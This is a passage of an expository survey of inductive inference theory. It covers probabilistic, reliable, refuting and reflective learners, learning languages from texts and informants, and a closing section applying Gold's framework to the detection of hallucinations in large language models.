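
### Learners that flip coins

A probabilistic learner may flip coins while it works, so that it can succeed on one run and fail on another with the same data. If chance could also decide whether the learner sends its error messages, a failure might go unreported. Kinber and Zeugmann rule this out with *one-sided error*. On every function in the universe, one of two things must happen:

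- The learner sends only finitely many error messages whatever the coins show, and it learns the function with probability at least p.
- The learner sends infinitely many error messages whatever the coins show.

The guarantee is weaker than ordinary reliability. If p is 1/2, up to half of the runs on a function of the first kind may fail even though the error messages stop. If the messages stop, the learner can learn the function, but it may not have done so on this run.

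Kinber and Zeugmann proved that, on any universe of total functions, learners with one-sided error can learn exactly the same classes as reliable frequency learners, which make no random choices. A learner *learns with frequency p* if, in the long run, one correct program makes up at least a share p of its outputs. It does so reliably if, on every function in the universe, it either learns the function with this frequency and sends finitely many error messages, or sends infinitely many error messages.

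Only the success probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3, … make a difference. If p is greater than 1/(n + 1) but at most 1/n, learning with probability p is equivalent to learning with probability 1/n. For example, an ordinary reliable learner can replace any learner with one-sided error that succeeds with probability 0.6, and learning with probability 0.4 is equivalent to learning with probability 0.5.

To replace coin flips with frequency, the new learner simulates every possible sequence of flips as a branching tree. It sends its d-th error message once every branch contains at least d error messages. If all branches contain infinitely many, this happens for every d, because the tree has only finitely many branches at each level. If they contain finitely many, the new learner sends only as many as the branch with the fewest. A method that Leonard Pitt developed for ordinary learners then extracts n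 sequences of conjectures from the tree. If the original learner succeeds, so does at least one of these sequences. The new learner outputs conjectures from the n sequences in turn.

For the other direction, one can arrange the outputs so that a correct program eventually fills every n-th place and error messages reach all n sequences. The new learner rolls an n-sided die once and follows the sequence the die selects.

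These regular breakpoints depend on the learner's freedom to revise its conjectures. In finite learning, where a learner gets only one conjecture, Ambainis reports the breakpoints 1, 2/3, 3/5, 4/7, … above 1/2, then an irregular series beginning 1/2, 24/49, 20/41.

### A class that is learnable half the time

Every step from 1/n to 1/(n + 1) makes more classes reliably learnable. For the step from 1 to 1/2, Kinber and Zeugmann adapt the construction from Barzdin's union theorem. For each learner Lᵢ, they build a function that begins i, b, 0, where b is the number of the program that carries out the construction. The program adds zeros until a conjecture of Lᵢ gives a value for the next input. It then puts a different, nonzero value there, adds a number larger than all its running times so far and another 0, and starts again.

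If this continues forever, program b computes the function, and Lᵢ makes infinitely many wrong conjectures. If the program gets stuck, the class instead contains the function that continues with zeros. Lᵢ fails on this function too because, from some point on, its conjectures give no value for the next input.

The reliable learner reads b from f(1) and alternates between two conjectures. One is program b, and the other is the data up to the last nonzero value, followed by zeros. The learner checks that the data have the right form and agree with program b, using the running times recorded in the data as time limits. If a check fails, it sends error messages forever. Otherwise, one of its two conjectures is eventually correct, so it learns the function with frequency 1/2.

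The combination of the finite-support class and the self-describing class also has a learner that is right half the time, but it has no reliable learner of this kind. Kinber and Zeugmann extended the theorem on finite changes to frequencies. The extended theorem implies that if the self-describing class had a reliable learner with frequency 1/n, so would the class of all recursive functions. No learner succeeds on all recursive functions with frequency 1/n for any n, so chance does not make the self-describing class reliably learnable either.

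### Why teams of reliable learners gain nothing

Zeugmann and Zilles describe Pitt's theorem that, for ordinary learners, a class is learnable with probability 1/n if and only if a team of n learners can learn it. Pitt (1984), in *Characterization of Probabilistic Inference*, also showed that more classes become learnable each time the required probability of success drops from 1/n to 1/(n + 1), and that requiring a probability between these two values makes no more classes learnable than requiring 1/n.

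Reliable learners can learn more with chance but not in teams, because any team of them can be combined into one reliable learner by Minicozzi's union theorem. A learner with frequency 1/2 has to meet weaker requirements than a team of two reliable learners, because its two sequences of conjectures share one set of error messages. If one sequence is correct, the other may be wrong forever without any warning.

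Zeugmann and Zilles credit Pitt with the result that unbounded nondeterminism, the ability to start by guessing any number, adds nothing to reliable learning in the limit. An ordinary learner with this ability could find the right program with a lucky guess. But if the learner must be reliable after every possible guess, the union theorem combines the learners for all guesses into a single reliable learner.

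By contrast, for every *a* ≥ 1, a single reliable learner that may make *a* errors can learn some class that no team of *a* ordinary, error-free learners can. Kinber and Zeugmann proved this by extending the construction with gaps to *a* gaps.

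## Learners that announce that they cannot learn

A reliable learner signals failure by changing its conjecture forever, so a user never sees the whole signal. In 1993, Yasuhito Mukouchi and Setsuo Arikawa proposed learners that signal failure in finite time. Such a learner converges to a correct conjecture if the target is in its class. Otherwise it outputs a refutation symbol and stops.

*Inductive Inference of Recursive Concepts* (Mukouchi, 1994) gives machine discovery as the purpose of such learners. When a program looks for the law behind experimental data, that law may not be among the hypotheses it started with. If it is not, an ordinary learner may search forever. A learner that can refute its whole set of hypotheses signals that the user needs to supply a different set.

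### Refuting a class of languages

Mukouchi and Arikawa studied languages, meaning sets of strings or numbers. Each of their classes comes with a list of its languages and an algorithm that decides whether any given string or number belongs to any given language on the list. The learner receives either a text, which lists only the members of the target language, or an informant, which labels every possible string as in or out. It must refute every language outside the class, including those whose membership no algorithm can decide.

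Mukouchi shows that a learner can do this from an informant if and only if the class meets two conditions:

1. For every language outside the class, some finite set of correctly labeled strings fits no language in the class.
2. An algorithm can decide whether any given finite set of labeled strings fits some language in the class.

If both conditions hold, the learner tests after each new string whether the data still fit some language in the class. If they do, it conjectures the first language on the list that fits; otherwise it refutes. The first condition is necessary because a learner that refutes while the data still fit some member of the class would also refute that member.

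The second condition is necessary by an argument that Mukouchi credits to Efim Kinber, which uses the learner to build the required algorithm. The algorithm feeds the learner the given labeled strings, then all other strings in a fixed order, trying both labels for each. The possible data form a branching tree, and the algorithm cuts off each branch where the learner refutes. If some language in the class fits the given strings, the learner never refutes on that language's branch and eventually conjectures a language that fits the strings, which the algorithm can check. If no language in the class fits, every infinite branch describes a language outside the class, so the learner refutes on all of them and only a finite tree remains. The algorithm explores the tree until it finds such a conjecture or has no branches left. The proof requires a learner that also refutes noncomputable languages,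 because an infinite branch may describe one.

The class of all finite languages fails the first condition. Any finite set of labeled strings fits some finite language, so a learner for this class can never refute an infinite language.

The class of pattern languages is not refutable, but adding the empty language makes it refutable. If the target is the empty language, every string has the label "out". These labels always fit a pattern with more variables than the longest string so far has letters, so the learner can never refute the original class. Once a string has the label "in", only finitely many patterns remain, because a pattern cannot be longer than a string it generates. The learner can check these patterns one by one and refute the class when none is left.

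Adding languages can make other classes refutable too. In one class, each language consists of the multiples of either of two different primes, such as the multiples of 3 or 5. The even numbers are outside this class, but any finite data about them also fit the multiples of 2 or p, for a large enough prime p, so the class is not refutable. It becomes refutable if it also includes the multiples of each single prime, because the learner can then learn the even numbers instead of refuting them.

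Mukouchi also found much larger refutable classes, defined by *elementary formal systems*, which derive strings by rules and resemble small logic programs. For every n, the class of languages definable by such systems with at most n rules is refutable from an informant if the rules meet a restriction on length.

### Why positive data allow so little

Refutation is much harder when the learner receives a text, which contains no negative examples. Suppose that a class contains the set of even numbers, and the target is the set of multiples of 4. Every number in the text is even, so the data never contradict the even numbers and the learner can never refute the class. The class must therefore also contain the multiples of 4, and every other nonempty set of even numbers.

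No class that contains an infinite language can meet this demand and still be learnable. To meet it, the class must also contain every nonempty finite subset of that language. One can then present a finite subset until the learner conjectures it, add a new element of the infinite language, and repeat. This produces a text for the infinite language on which the learner never settles. So a class that is refutable from texts contains only finite languages.

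Even the class of all nonempty finite languages is too large to be refutable, because every finite part of a text for an infinite language fits some language in the class. The class of languages with between one and n elements is refutable, because the learner can refute it as soon as it sees n + 1 different elements. Mukouchi's general condition for refutability is that the class contains every nonempty subset of its members, has no infinite sequence of ever larger languages, and allows an algorithm to decide whether given finite data fit one of its languages.

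Steffen Lange and Phil Watson removed the main cause of this limitation in 1994. Under their *justified refutation*, a learner must refute a text only if some finite part of it fits no language in the class. For example, a learner for the class whose only language is the set of even numbers must refute a text that contains 3, but need not refute a text for the multiples of 4. Sanjay Jain's *Learning with Refutation* (1998) extended this model to languages whose members an algorithm can list but not necessarily decide, and let the learner either identify or refute each text in a chosen set. Jain and colleagues report that, for a natural choice of this set, justified refutation is possible for every class that is learnable from texts. However, a target outside the class may go unrefuted because every finite part of its text fits some language in the class.

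*Refuting Learning Revisited* (Merkle and Stephan, 2001) keeps the requirement to refute but weakens the signal. Its *limit-refuting* learning from texts lies between refuting and reliable learning. The paper also adds true logical statements about the target to the data. For example, "for every x, there is a larger y in the set" is true only of infinite sets, so a learner for the finite sets can refute when it sees this statement. The statement has two layers of quantifiers, "for every" and "there is". Merkle and Stephan show that statements with a single "for every" layer are not enough for limit-refuting learning of the class of finite sets if they may use only order and the successor function x + 1. If the statements may also use addition and multiplication, then for every k some class requires k + 1 layers.

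### Three ways to refute a function

For recursive functions, Jain and colleagues compare three signals. In each case the learner must converge to a correct program on every function in its class, and it must refute every recursive function that it does not learn. The collections differ in what counts as refuting:

- **RefEx**: the learner outputs the refutation symbol at some step and at every step after it. It never outputs the symbol on a function that it learns.
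- **WRefEx** (W for "weak"): the learner converges to the symbol, but it may output the symbol and take it back finitely many times before that.
- **R-REL**: the learner outputs the symbol infinitely often. This is equivalent to ordinary reliable learning.

None of these learners converges to a wrong program on a recursive function. But only RefEx lets a user act with certainty on a single refutation symbol, for instance by changing the learner or its hypotheses. In WRefEx, the learner may later withdraw the symbol. In all three models, the absence of a symbol so far does not show that the learner will succeed, because the refutation may come later.

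A simple class in RefEx contains the zero function and all functions that are 0 up to some point and 1 from then on. The learner conjectures the zero function until a 1 arrives, then conjectures that the 1s continue. It refutes if it sees a value above 1 or a 0 after a 1. If the target is 0 for a million inputs and then 2, the learner refutes only when it sees the 2.

These requirements differ from those of Mukouchi and Arikawa in two ways. The learner may learn functions outside its class instead of refuting them, so any subset of a class in RefEx is also in RefEx. The requirements also don't cover the learner's behavior on noncomputable functions.

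### What separates them

Jain and colleagues prove that each weaker signal makes more classes learnable:

RefEx ⊂ WRefEx ⊂ R-REL

The class that separates RefEx from WRefEx consists of the zero function and all functions that have positive values up to some point and zeros from then on, such as 3, 1, 4, 0, 0, …. A weak refuter for this class outputs the symbol as long as all values are positive, so it outputs only the symbol on a function that is positive everywhere. When the first 0 arrives, it withdraws the symbol and conjectures that zeros follow forever. If a positive value comes after a 0, it returns to the symbol for good.

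A RefEx learner cannot withdraw the symbol. If it refuted an everywhere positive function after n values, it would also refute the function that has those n values followed by zeros, which is in the class it must learn. So it cannot refute any such function, and would have to learn every recursive function that is positive everywhere. Subtracting 1 from each value turns these functions into all the recursive functions, and no learner can learn them all.

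The argument applies to any function g if every finite beginning of g is also the beginning of another function in the class. A RefEx learner can never refute g, so it must learn g. The zero function has this property in the class of zeros followed by ones, and the learner meets the requirement because it learns the zero function.

R-REL is larger than WRefEx because it contains the finite-support class and WRefEx does not. A weak refuter converges on every recursive function, either to a correct program or to the refutation symbol. But any learner for the finite-support class changes its output infinitely often on some recursive function, even if it can output the refutation symbol. This follows from the proof that the class has no confident learner.

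The proof uses only the fact that every finite sequence begins some function in the class. Jain and colleagues call such a class *initially complete*. The data never rule out that the target is in the class, so no learner for the whole class can settle on "I cannot learn this" for every function it cannot learn. It can do so for particular functions. For example, a learner for the finite-support class can output the symbol for as long as the data match the powers-of-ten function. But it will keep changing its output forever on some other recursive function, so it has to signal failure there by never settling, as in R-REL.

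### How much a final refutation allows

Although RefEx is the strictest of the three, it contains classes outside NUM. One is the time-limited class, where f(x + 1) limits the running time of program f(0) on input x. This class is in RefEx because a learner can refute as soon as the program exceeds a limit or returns a wrong value.

RefEx even contains such classes of yes-or-no functions. This is surprising, because a class of yes-or-no functions that is reliably learnable on all total functions must be in NUM. Jain and colleagues use a class from Case and colleagues. Each function in the class begins with some number e of zeros followed by a 1, and given e, an algorithm can compute a program p(e) for the function. The functions can take arbitrarily long to compute, but p(e) is almost as fast as possible. Any other program j for the same function is faster than p(e) by more than a fixed computable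 allowance on at most j + 1 large inputs.

The learner reads e from the data and outputs p(e). It refutes in two cases:

- The program p(e) returns a wrong value.
- Some program j that agrees with the data beats p(e) by more than the allowance on j + 2 large inputs.

In the second case, p(e) runs forever on every input from some point on, so the learner finds no wrong value there. If the target is recursive, some program j computes it and halts on every input, so j eventually beats p(e) often enough. A noncomputable target has no such program, and the learner may keep p(e) forever without refuting. The learner's guarantee therefore depends on the target being recursive.

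### Refuting as classification

Jain and colleagues also show that refutable learning splits into two separate tasks. A class belongs to one of the three collections if and only if it is part of some class S that meets two conditions. S must be learnable in the limit, and there must be an algorithm for S that can give certain reports as it receives more and more values of a recursive function f.

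| Collection | Reports if f is in S | Reports if f is outside S |
|---|---|---|
| RefEx | Never "out" | "Out" at some step |
| WRefEx | "In" from some step on | "Out" from some step on |
| R-REL | "In" from some step on | "Don't know" infinitely often |

One can build a refuting learner by running an ordinary learner for S alongside this algorithm and replacing the learner's conjecture with the refutation symbol when the algorithm reports "out" or "don't know". For RefEx, the symbol then stays forever. Conversely, given a refuting learner, S is the set of all functions it learns, and its refutation symbols provide the algorithm's reports.

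RefEx has a more concrete description. The learner has two lists. The first contains programs of the kind Wiehagen used to characterize LIM, with a computable bound on where any two of them first differ. The second contains forbidden beginnings. Every recursive function must either have a program on the first list or start with a sequence on the second, but not both. The learner searches the two lists in parallel and refutes when the data match a forbidden beginning. For the class of zeros followed by ones, the forbidden beginnings are those that contain a value above 1 or a 0 after a 1.

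### Unions and hardest classes

All three collections are closed under finite unions. For RefEx and WRefEx, the combined learner outputs the first learner's conjecture, unless that is the refutation symbol, in which case it outputs the second learner's. If the first learner converges to a program, the program is correct, and if it converges to the symbol, the combined learner eventually always gives the second learner's output.

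Minicozzi's theorem for R-REL also covers unions of infinitely many classes if an algorithm can list their learners, but the same is not true for RefEx and WRefEx. Each class containing a single finite-support function is in RefEx, because a learner can conjecture that function until the data contradict it and then refute. The union of these classes is the class of all finite-support functions, which is not even in WRefEx. After any finite sequence of data, infinitely many of the single-function learners have not yet refuted.

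The collections also differ in whether they contain a hardest class. Freivalds, Kinber and Smith called a class S *reducible* to a class C if two algorithms exist. The first translates every function in S into a function in C as the values arrive. The second turns any sequence of conjectures that converges to a program for the translated function into a sequence that converges to a program for the original. Combining these algorithms with a learner for C gives a learner for S. A class in a collection is hardest if every class in the collection is reducible to it.

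The finite-support class is hardest in all of LIM, and therefore in R-REL too. The proof takes any learner and translates each function f into a record of the learner's mind changes on f. Whenever the learner changes its mind, the record contains the new conjecture plus one, with the initial conjecture counted as a change. At every other step it contains 0. If the learner converges on f, the record has finite support, and its last nonzero value is the final conjecture plus one. A program for the record is therefore enough to find a program for f in the limit.

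RefEx and WRefEx contain no hardest class. Suppose that C is in WRefEx, with learner M. For each possible translation into C, one can build functions that defeat it:

1. Start with a short sequence b and consider two functions, b followed by zeros and b followed by ones. Put both into a new class.
2. Translate both and run M on the translations. If its outputs ever differ, M has changed its output on at least one of them. Extend b along that function, past the change, and return to step 1.

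This process must stop, because otherwise M would change its output forever on a recursive function. It stops at two different functions, and M always gives the same output on their translations. If both translations are in C, M converges to one correct program for both, so the translations are the same function. A second algorithm then cannot recover the two originals from it. Jain and colleagues show that the new class is in RefEx, although it is not reducible to C.

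### Looser success does not buy a stricter signal

Jain and colleagues show that a weaker standard of success does not make up for requiring a learner to signal more strictly that it cannot learn. Under the weaker standard, the learner may switch programs forever, as in behaviorally correct learning, and each program may be wrong on up to *a* inputs, for some fixed number *a*. The number must be fixed because if any finite number of errors were allowed, Harrington's learner would succeed on every recursive function, leaving nothing to refute.

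The finite-support class is in R-REL but has no weak refuter. The proof adapts the construction from Barzdin's union theorem. Each stage continues until the learner outputs a conjecture that returns 0 on *a* + 1 later inputs, then sets the function to 1 at those inputs. On the resulting recursive function, the learner outputs infinitely many programs with more than *a* errors, so it neither learns the function nor converges to the refutation symbol.

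A similar gap separates WRefEx from RefEx. Let M₀, M₁, M₂, … be a computable list of learners that contains a suitable one for every class learnable in the RefEx sense with the looser standard. The class that shows the gap contains the zero function and, for each i, at most one other function. To find that function, we search the finite sequences of zeros and ones that start with i zeros and a 1 for one on which Mᵢ outputs the refutation symbol. If there is one, the function is the first such sequence followed by zeros forever.

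- If the search succeeds, Mᵢ refutes a function in the class.
- If the search fails, Mᵢ never refutes any yes-or-no function that starts with i zeros and a 1. It would then have to learn all the recursive ones, and no learner can do this even with *a* errors in each program.

So no RefEx learner exists, even under the looser standard. A weak refuter succeeds without that looser standard. It conjectures the zero function until the first 1 arrives, then outputs the symbol while it searches. If the search succeeds, it conjectures the function it found, and it returns to the symbol permanently if the data contradict that function.

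A class can be trivial to learn and still have no learner that gives even the weakest signal. Take the yes-or-no functions for which the position of the first 1 is the number of a program that computes the function. A learner can name the right program as soon as it sees the 1, with no mind changes. Now suppose that M learns this class under the looser standard and outputs the symbol infinitely often on every recursive function that it does not learn. By the fixed-point theorem, some program e returns e zeros and a 1, then repeatedly searches for an extension of the sequence that makes M output the symbol again. If the search always succeeds, e computes a function in the class on which M outputs the symbol infinitely often. If the search ever fails, M outputs no further symbol on any continuation, so it would have to learn every recursive yes-or-no function that begins with the values produced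 so far.

Tolerating errors does help if the signal stays the same. The class built with gaps is learnable with one error but not with none, and it has a learner that refutes once and for all by outputting the symbol when the construction's program contradicts the data. With more gaps, the construction shows that every additional error makes more classes learnable in RefEx and WRefEx, as in R-REL. The same is true of behaviorally correct learning, a result that settled a question about reliable learners left open by Kinber and Zeugmann.

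### Learners that check whether the data still fit

Klaus Jantke proposed a different kind of self-assessment in 1995. His *reflective* learners signal whether the data so far are within their competence. In *Reflexive Induktive Inferenz rekursiver Funktionen*, Grieser calls a finite beginning of a function *acceptable* if the learner learns some function that starts with it, and *unacceptable* otherwise. A reflective learner has a second algorithm that outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) after each value. Its output must converge to 1 on every function that the learner learns, and to 0 on every function with an unacceptable beginning.

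These two cases leave out the functions that the learner cannot learn even though all their beginnings are acceptable. A refuting learner has to signal its failure on these functions, but a reflective learner does not. For example, every finite sequence is acceptable to the finite-support learner, so an algorithm that always outputs 1 meets Grieser's definition. That algorithm outputs 1 even on the function that is 1 everywhere, which the learner never learns.

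A reflective learner can also settle on a wrong program. An example is the learner for the class that separates CONS from LIM, which contains the functions whose last value above 1 is the number of a program for the whole function. This learner outputs the latest value above 1. Every finite sequence begins some function in the class, so the second algorithm can again always output 1. If the data are 5, 0, 0, 1, … with no further value above 1, and program 5 computes a different function, the learner outputs 5 forever and the second algorithm still outputs 1 forever. No learner for this class is reliable on the recursive functions. Changing the first value of any recursive yes-or-no function to a suitable j puts it in the class, so by the theorem on finite changes, a reliable learner for the class would yield a learner for all such functions, which is impossible.

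For learning in the limit, a class has a reflective learner if and only if it is part of some initially complete class in LIM. If it is part of such a class, the larger class's learner works if it accepts all data. Conversely, if a class has a reflective learner, we can take all the functions that learner learns and add every unacceptable beginning followed by zeros forever. The enlarged class is initially complete, and a new learner can learn it by following the old learner while the second algorithm outputs 1 and the finite-support learner while it outputs 0.

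The self-describing class has no reflective learner. Barzdin's proof that no learner can handle both this class and the finite-support class works equally well with any other initially complete class in place of the latter. On the other hand, every class in R-REL has a reflective learner, because its union with the finite-support class is still in R-REL. Writing LIM-Refl for the collection of classes with a reflective learner, we get

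RefEx ⊂ WRefEx ⊂ R-REL ⊂ LIM-Refl ⊂ LIM

Grieser also distinguishes reflective learners by the mistakes they may make before their judgment settles. An *optimistic* learner never rejects an acceptable beginning, a *pessimistic* learner never accepts an unacceptable one, and an *exact* learner makes neither mistake. All of these are equally powerful for learning in the limit, because a learner that accepts every beginning is exact when the class is initially complete.

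For consistent learning, exact reflection removes the differences between CONS, R-CONS and T-CONS. A learner that is consistent only on its own class becomes consistent on all data if it follows its usual method while the beginning is acceptable and otherwise outputs a program for the data followed by zeros. Conversely, combining any T-CONS learner with the finite-support learner makes every beginning acceptable. So the classes that have consistent learners with exact reflection are exactly those in T-CONS. Grieser found that, in general, adding reflection preserves the order of the standard kinds of learning, although some of them coincide. This order is the same whether the values arrive in their natural order or in any other.

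## Languages learned from positive examples only

The value of a function at an input rules out every other value there. If f(3) is 5, any program that returns 7 on input 3 is wrong. A positive example of a language need not rule out any other string. A string that has not yet appeared in a text may be outside the language or may appear later. An informant eventually labels every string as inside or outside the language.

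A learner learns a language from texts if it converges to a correct description on every text for that language. In *A Guided Tour Across the Boundaries of Learning Recursive Languages*, Zeugmann and Lange call lists of nonempty languages with a shared membership test *indexed families*. Mukouchi and Arikawa studied such families, which correspond to the computable lists of functions that define NUM.

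*Learning from Informants* (Aschenbach, Kötzing and Seidel, 2018) illustrates the difference between informants and texts with the sets of natural numbers that leave out only finitely many numbers. From an informant, a learner can conjecture all numbers except those labeled "out" so far. After "60 is in" and "2 is out", for example, it conjectures all numbers except 2. It is correct once every missing number has appeared. No learner can learn this class of sets from texts.

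The difficulty already arises in a small part of the class. The *missing-number class* contains the set of all natural numbers and, for each number x, the set of all numbers except x. Suppose a learner learns this class from texts. We present 1, 2, 3, … until the learner conjectures all numbers except 0, which it must eventually do because the data may continue as a text for that set. We then present 0, skip the next number, and present larger ones until the learner conjectures that only the skipped number is missing. We present that number too, and repeat. Every number eventually appears, so the sequence is a text for the set of all numbers, but the learner never stops changing its conjecture.

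### Gold's theorem and Angluin's tell-tales

Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can learn from texts a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. The same argument shows that a class refutable from texts cannot contain an infinite language. Gold's theorem means that even the regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize, cannot be learned from texts. Mukouchi recalls that the theorem discouraged researchers until Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which indexed families are learnable from texts.

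The learner risks overgeneralizing, which means conjecturing a language that contains the whole target and other strings as well. No string in a text for the target contradicts such a conjecture. Angluin's condition lets the learner avoid this error. A *tell-tale* of a language L is a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once all of T has appeared, the learner can conjecture L without the risk that the target is a proper subset of L.

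Angluin proved that an indexed family is learnable from texts if and only if an algorithm can list the elements of a tell-tale for each of its languages. The algorithm need not announce when a list is complete. After n examples, the learner runs the algorithm for n steps on each of the first n languages and conjectures the first language that meets two conditions:

- It contains all the examples.
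- The examples contain every element of its tell-tale found so far.

If a wrong language that comes before the target on the list lacks some member of the target, the text eventually contradicts it. If it contains the whole target and more, the target can't contain all of the wrong language's tell-tale, so from some point on, the second condition always fails.

In the missing-number class, the set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers is also contained in a set that leaves out some other number. If we remove the set of all numbers, the rest of the class is learnable, because the learner can guess that the smallest number it has not yet seen is the missing one.

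Another learnable class contains, for each positive integer i, the set of positive multiples of i. The number i alone is a tell-tale for that set, since any set in the class that contains i also contains all multiples of i. The learner can conjecture the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples. After seeing 12 and 18, it conjectures the multiples of 6.

The pattern languages are also learnable from texts, because each string belongs to only finitely many of them, and Angluin showed that this condition is sufficient. Mukouchi credits Wright with extending this result to unions of at most n pattern languages, for any fixed n.

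Letting the learner make several guesses at once helps with some classes. For the missing-number class, two guesses are enough: the set of all numbers, and the set without the smallest unseen number. But *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) gives a class of sets of integers for which two guesses are not enough. Its adversary makes any two-guess learner fail on either the set of all integers or the set without one particular integer, depending on the learner.

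### Reliable learners can learn only finite languages

The learner that looks for a single missing number is unreliable. On a text for the even numbers, it settles on the set of all numbers except 1, and no example in the text contradicts this conjecture.

Mukouchi credits Sakurai with adapting reliability from functions to languages and with proving that an indexed family has a learner that is reliable on all texts if and only if the family contains no infinite language.

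To learn finite languages, a learner can conjecture exactly the set of strings it has seen so far. It settles on the correct conjecture if the language is finite and keeps changing its conjecture forever if the language is infinite. It therefore reliably learns the class of all finite languages from texts, although no learner can refute that class from texts.

For the other direction, suppose that a learner M learns an infinite language L from texts.

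1. There is a finite sample of members of L after which M keeps its conjecture, whatever further members of L it receives. Otherwise, one could extend any sample with members of L to force another mind change, add the next member of L, and repeat. The result would be a text for L on which M never converges.
2. The conjecture that M keeps after this sample describes L, because the sample followed by any text for L is itself a text for L.
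3. Now repeat the sample forever. The resulting sequence is a text for the finite language F that contains only the strings in the sample. M still receives only members of L, so it never changes its conjecture. It therefore converges to a description of L, which is wrong because F is finite and L is not.

Learning theorists call the sample in step 1 a *locking sequence*. For the learner that takes greatest common divisors, the sample 4, 6 is a locking sequence for the even numbers. If the target contains only 4 and 6, the learner conjectures the even numbers forever on the text 4, 6, 4, 6, ….

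The proof does not depend on the learner being an algorithm. Even a learner with unlimited computing power would fail here, because the data do not contain the information it needs. By contrast, a learner fails to learn all recursive functions because it cannot tell a slow program from one that never halts.

### Smaller universes of texts

The proof uses M's reliability only on finite languages, so perhaps a reliable learner could learn more in a universe without them. Suppose a learner for L is reliable on some universe, and let L′ be a language in that universe that is a subset of L and contains every string in the locking sequence. The locking sequence followed by a text for L′ is also a text for L′, and on it the learner keeps conjecturing L. Since the learner is reliable, L′ must equal L. The strings in the locking sequence are therefore a tell-tale of L within the whole universe, not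 just within the class being learned.

This also rules out the universe of all infinite languages. Removing a single string outside the proposed tell-tale from any infinite language leaves another infinite language, so a learner that is reliable on this universe cannot learn any of its languages.

Reliability becomes possible if the universe omits enough subsets of the target. Suppose the universe consists of the set of even numbers and all sets with at least one odd member. A learner can conjecture the even numbers until an odd number appears and then change its conjecture at every step. However, the user must already know that the target is not a smaller set of even numbers, and the learner cannot check this.

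Sakurai also studied a weaker guarantee, *semi-reliable* learning, which does not restrict the universe. If a semi-reliable learner converges when the target is outside its class, its final conjecture must be a minimal language in the class that contains the target, meaning that no proper subset of the conjecture in the class also contains it. Every indexed family that is learnable from texts has a semi-reliable learner, and Angluin's learner with tell-tales is one.

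For example, the greatest-common-divisor learner settles on the multiples of 6 when given a text for the set {12, 18}. This conjecture is wrong, but it is the smallest set of multiples that contains both numbers. A user who knows that the learner has converged can therefore trust it when it excludes a number, but not when it includes one.

### Why informants restore reliability

An informant must eventually label every string, so repeating a locking sequence does not produce one. If the target is {4, 6} and the learner conjectures the even numbers, the informant will eventually label 8 as not in the language, which shows the conjecture is wrong.

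Identification by enumeration works on informants as it does for functions, because a language that agrees with every label must be the target. Every indexed family therefore has a learner that is reliable on all informants. Mukouchi's version moves at most one language down the list per example, which avoids an endless search when the target is outside the family.

An informant is equivalent to a table of values of a yes-or-no function that is 1 on the members of the language and 0 elsewhere, so the results on functions show that this method is as powerful as possible. A class of yes-or-no functions is reliably learnable on all total functions only if it is in NUM. A class of decidable languages therefore has a learner that is reliable on all informants and conjectures decision programs only if the class is part of an indexed family.

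Any indexed family that is finitely learnable from informants, which give both positive and negative examples, is also learnable in the limit from texts, which give only positive ones. Mukouchi attributes this result to Lange and Zeugmann. A finite learner must give a single, final conjecture. This is possible from informants only if each language L has a finite set T of members and a finite set F of nonmembers that together fit no other language in the family. T is then a tell-tale of L, because any language in the family that contains T and lies inside L also avoids F, and so must be L. The converse fails, since unions of at most two pattern languages are learnable in the limit from texts but not finitely learnable from informants.

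### Detecting false statements

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) use Gold's setting to ask whether an algorithm could detect hallucinations after seeing only true statements.

In their model, K is the set of true statements, and G is the set of statements that the language model can produce. The detector is not given K, but it has a list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃, …, one of which is K, and can test whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate. At each step it receives another member of K and can check whether each of finitely many statements is in G. It then outputs 1 to indicate that every statement in G is true, or 0 to indicate that G contains a false statement. The detector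 succeeds if, for every K on the list, every text for K and every set G, its output is correct from some step on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists if and only if the list is learnable in the limit from texts. A learner can be turned into a detector that checks the first t statements, in some fixed ordering of all possible statements, against the learner's current conjecture. The detector outputs 0 if one of them is in G but not in the conjecture, and 1 otherwise. Once the learner has settled on K, the detector finds the first false statement in G, if there is one, as soon as t is large enough.

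The converse uses the detector to prevent overgeneralization. After t examples, the new learner considers the languages among the first t on the list that contain all the examples. It gives each one to the detector as G, as if it were the output of a language model, and conjectures the first that receives the verdict 1. Suppose a wrong language comes before K on the list. If it lacks a member of K, the examples eventually eliminate it. If it contains all of K and more, the extra members are false statements, so the detector eventually outputs 0. K itself eventually gets the verdict 1 and keeps it, so the learner settles on K.

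The missing-number class therefore has no detector. Let G be the set of all numbers. G contains no false statements if K is also the set of all numbers, and exactly one if K leaves out one number. No finite part of a text shows which is the case.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the sets of multiples of 1, 2, 3, … and mistakenly state that no detector exists for them. By their own theorem a detector does exist, because the greatest common divisor of the examples identifies the target, even though the set of all numbers remains consistent with every example, as they point out. The mistake does not affect the theorem. Their summary that detection is impossible for "most" collections is informal, since it is based on how few classes meet Angluin's condition and not on a count of classes.

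The answer changes if the detector receives an informant, which labels every possible statement as true or false. The detector can then output 1 until a statement labeled false turns out to be in G, and 0 from then on. A 0 is certain and final, but a 1 is always provisional. This method works for every list of candidates, even one that omits K, because it never consults the list.

Karbasi and colleagues connect this result with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge a model's outputs. The connection is only an analogy, because their proof assumes that every false statement eventually receives a label, and people can label only a small fraction of them. The researchers leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it can tolerate wrong labels.

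The negative result also depends on a strict standard, under which a single false statement among infinitely many counts as a hallucination. For a finite set of statements, positive examples are enough for a detector to be correct in the limit for any K. The detector outputs 0 until every statement in the set has appeared in the text, and 1 from then on. This detector is of little practical use, since a true statement may take arbitrarily long to appear.

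A detector for infinite sets cannot be both reliable on all texts and useful. Suppose a detector settles on the verdict 1 for some infinite G inside K on every text for K. Then some finite sample of true statements, called a locking sequence, makes it output 1 forever, whatever members of K follow. Now suppose only the statements in that sample are true and the text repeats them forever. The detector still outputs 1, although all but finitely many statements in G are now false.

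Karbasi and colleagues assume that the examples contain no errors. Earlier research on identification relaxed this assumption. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) describes a 1994 model in which Jain allowed infinitely many errors but limited how densely they occur.

### Generating without identifying

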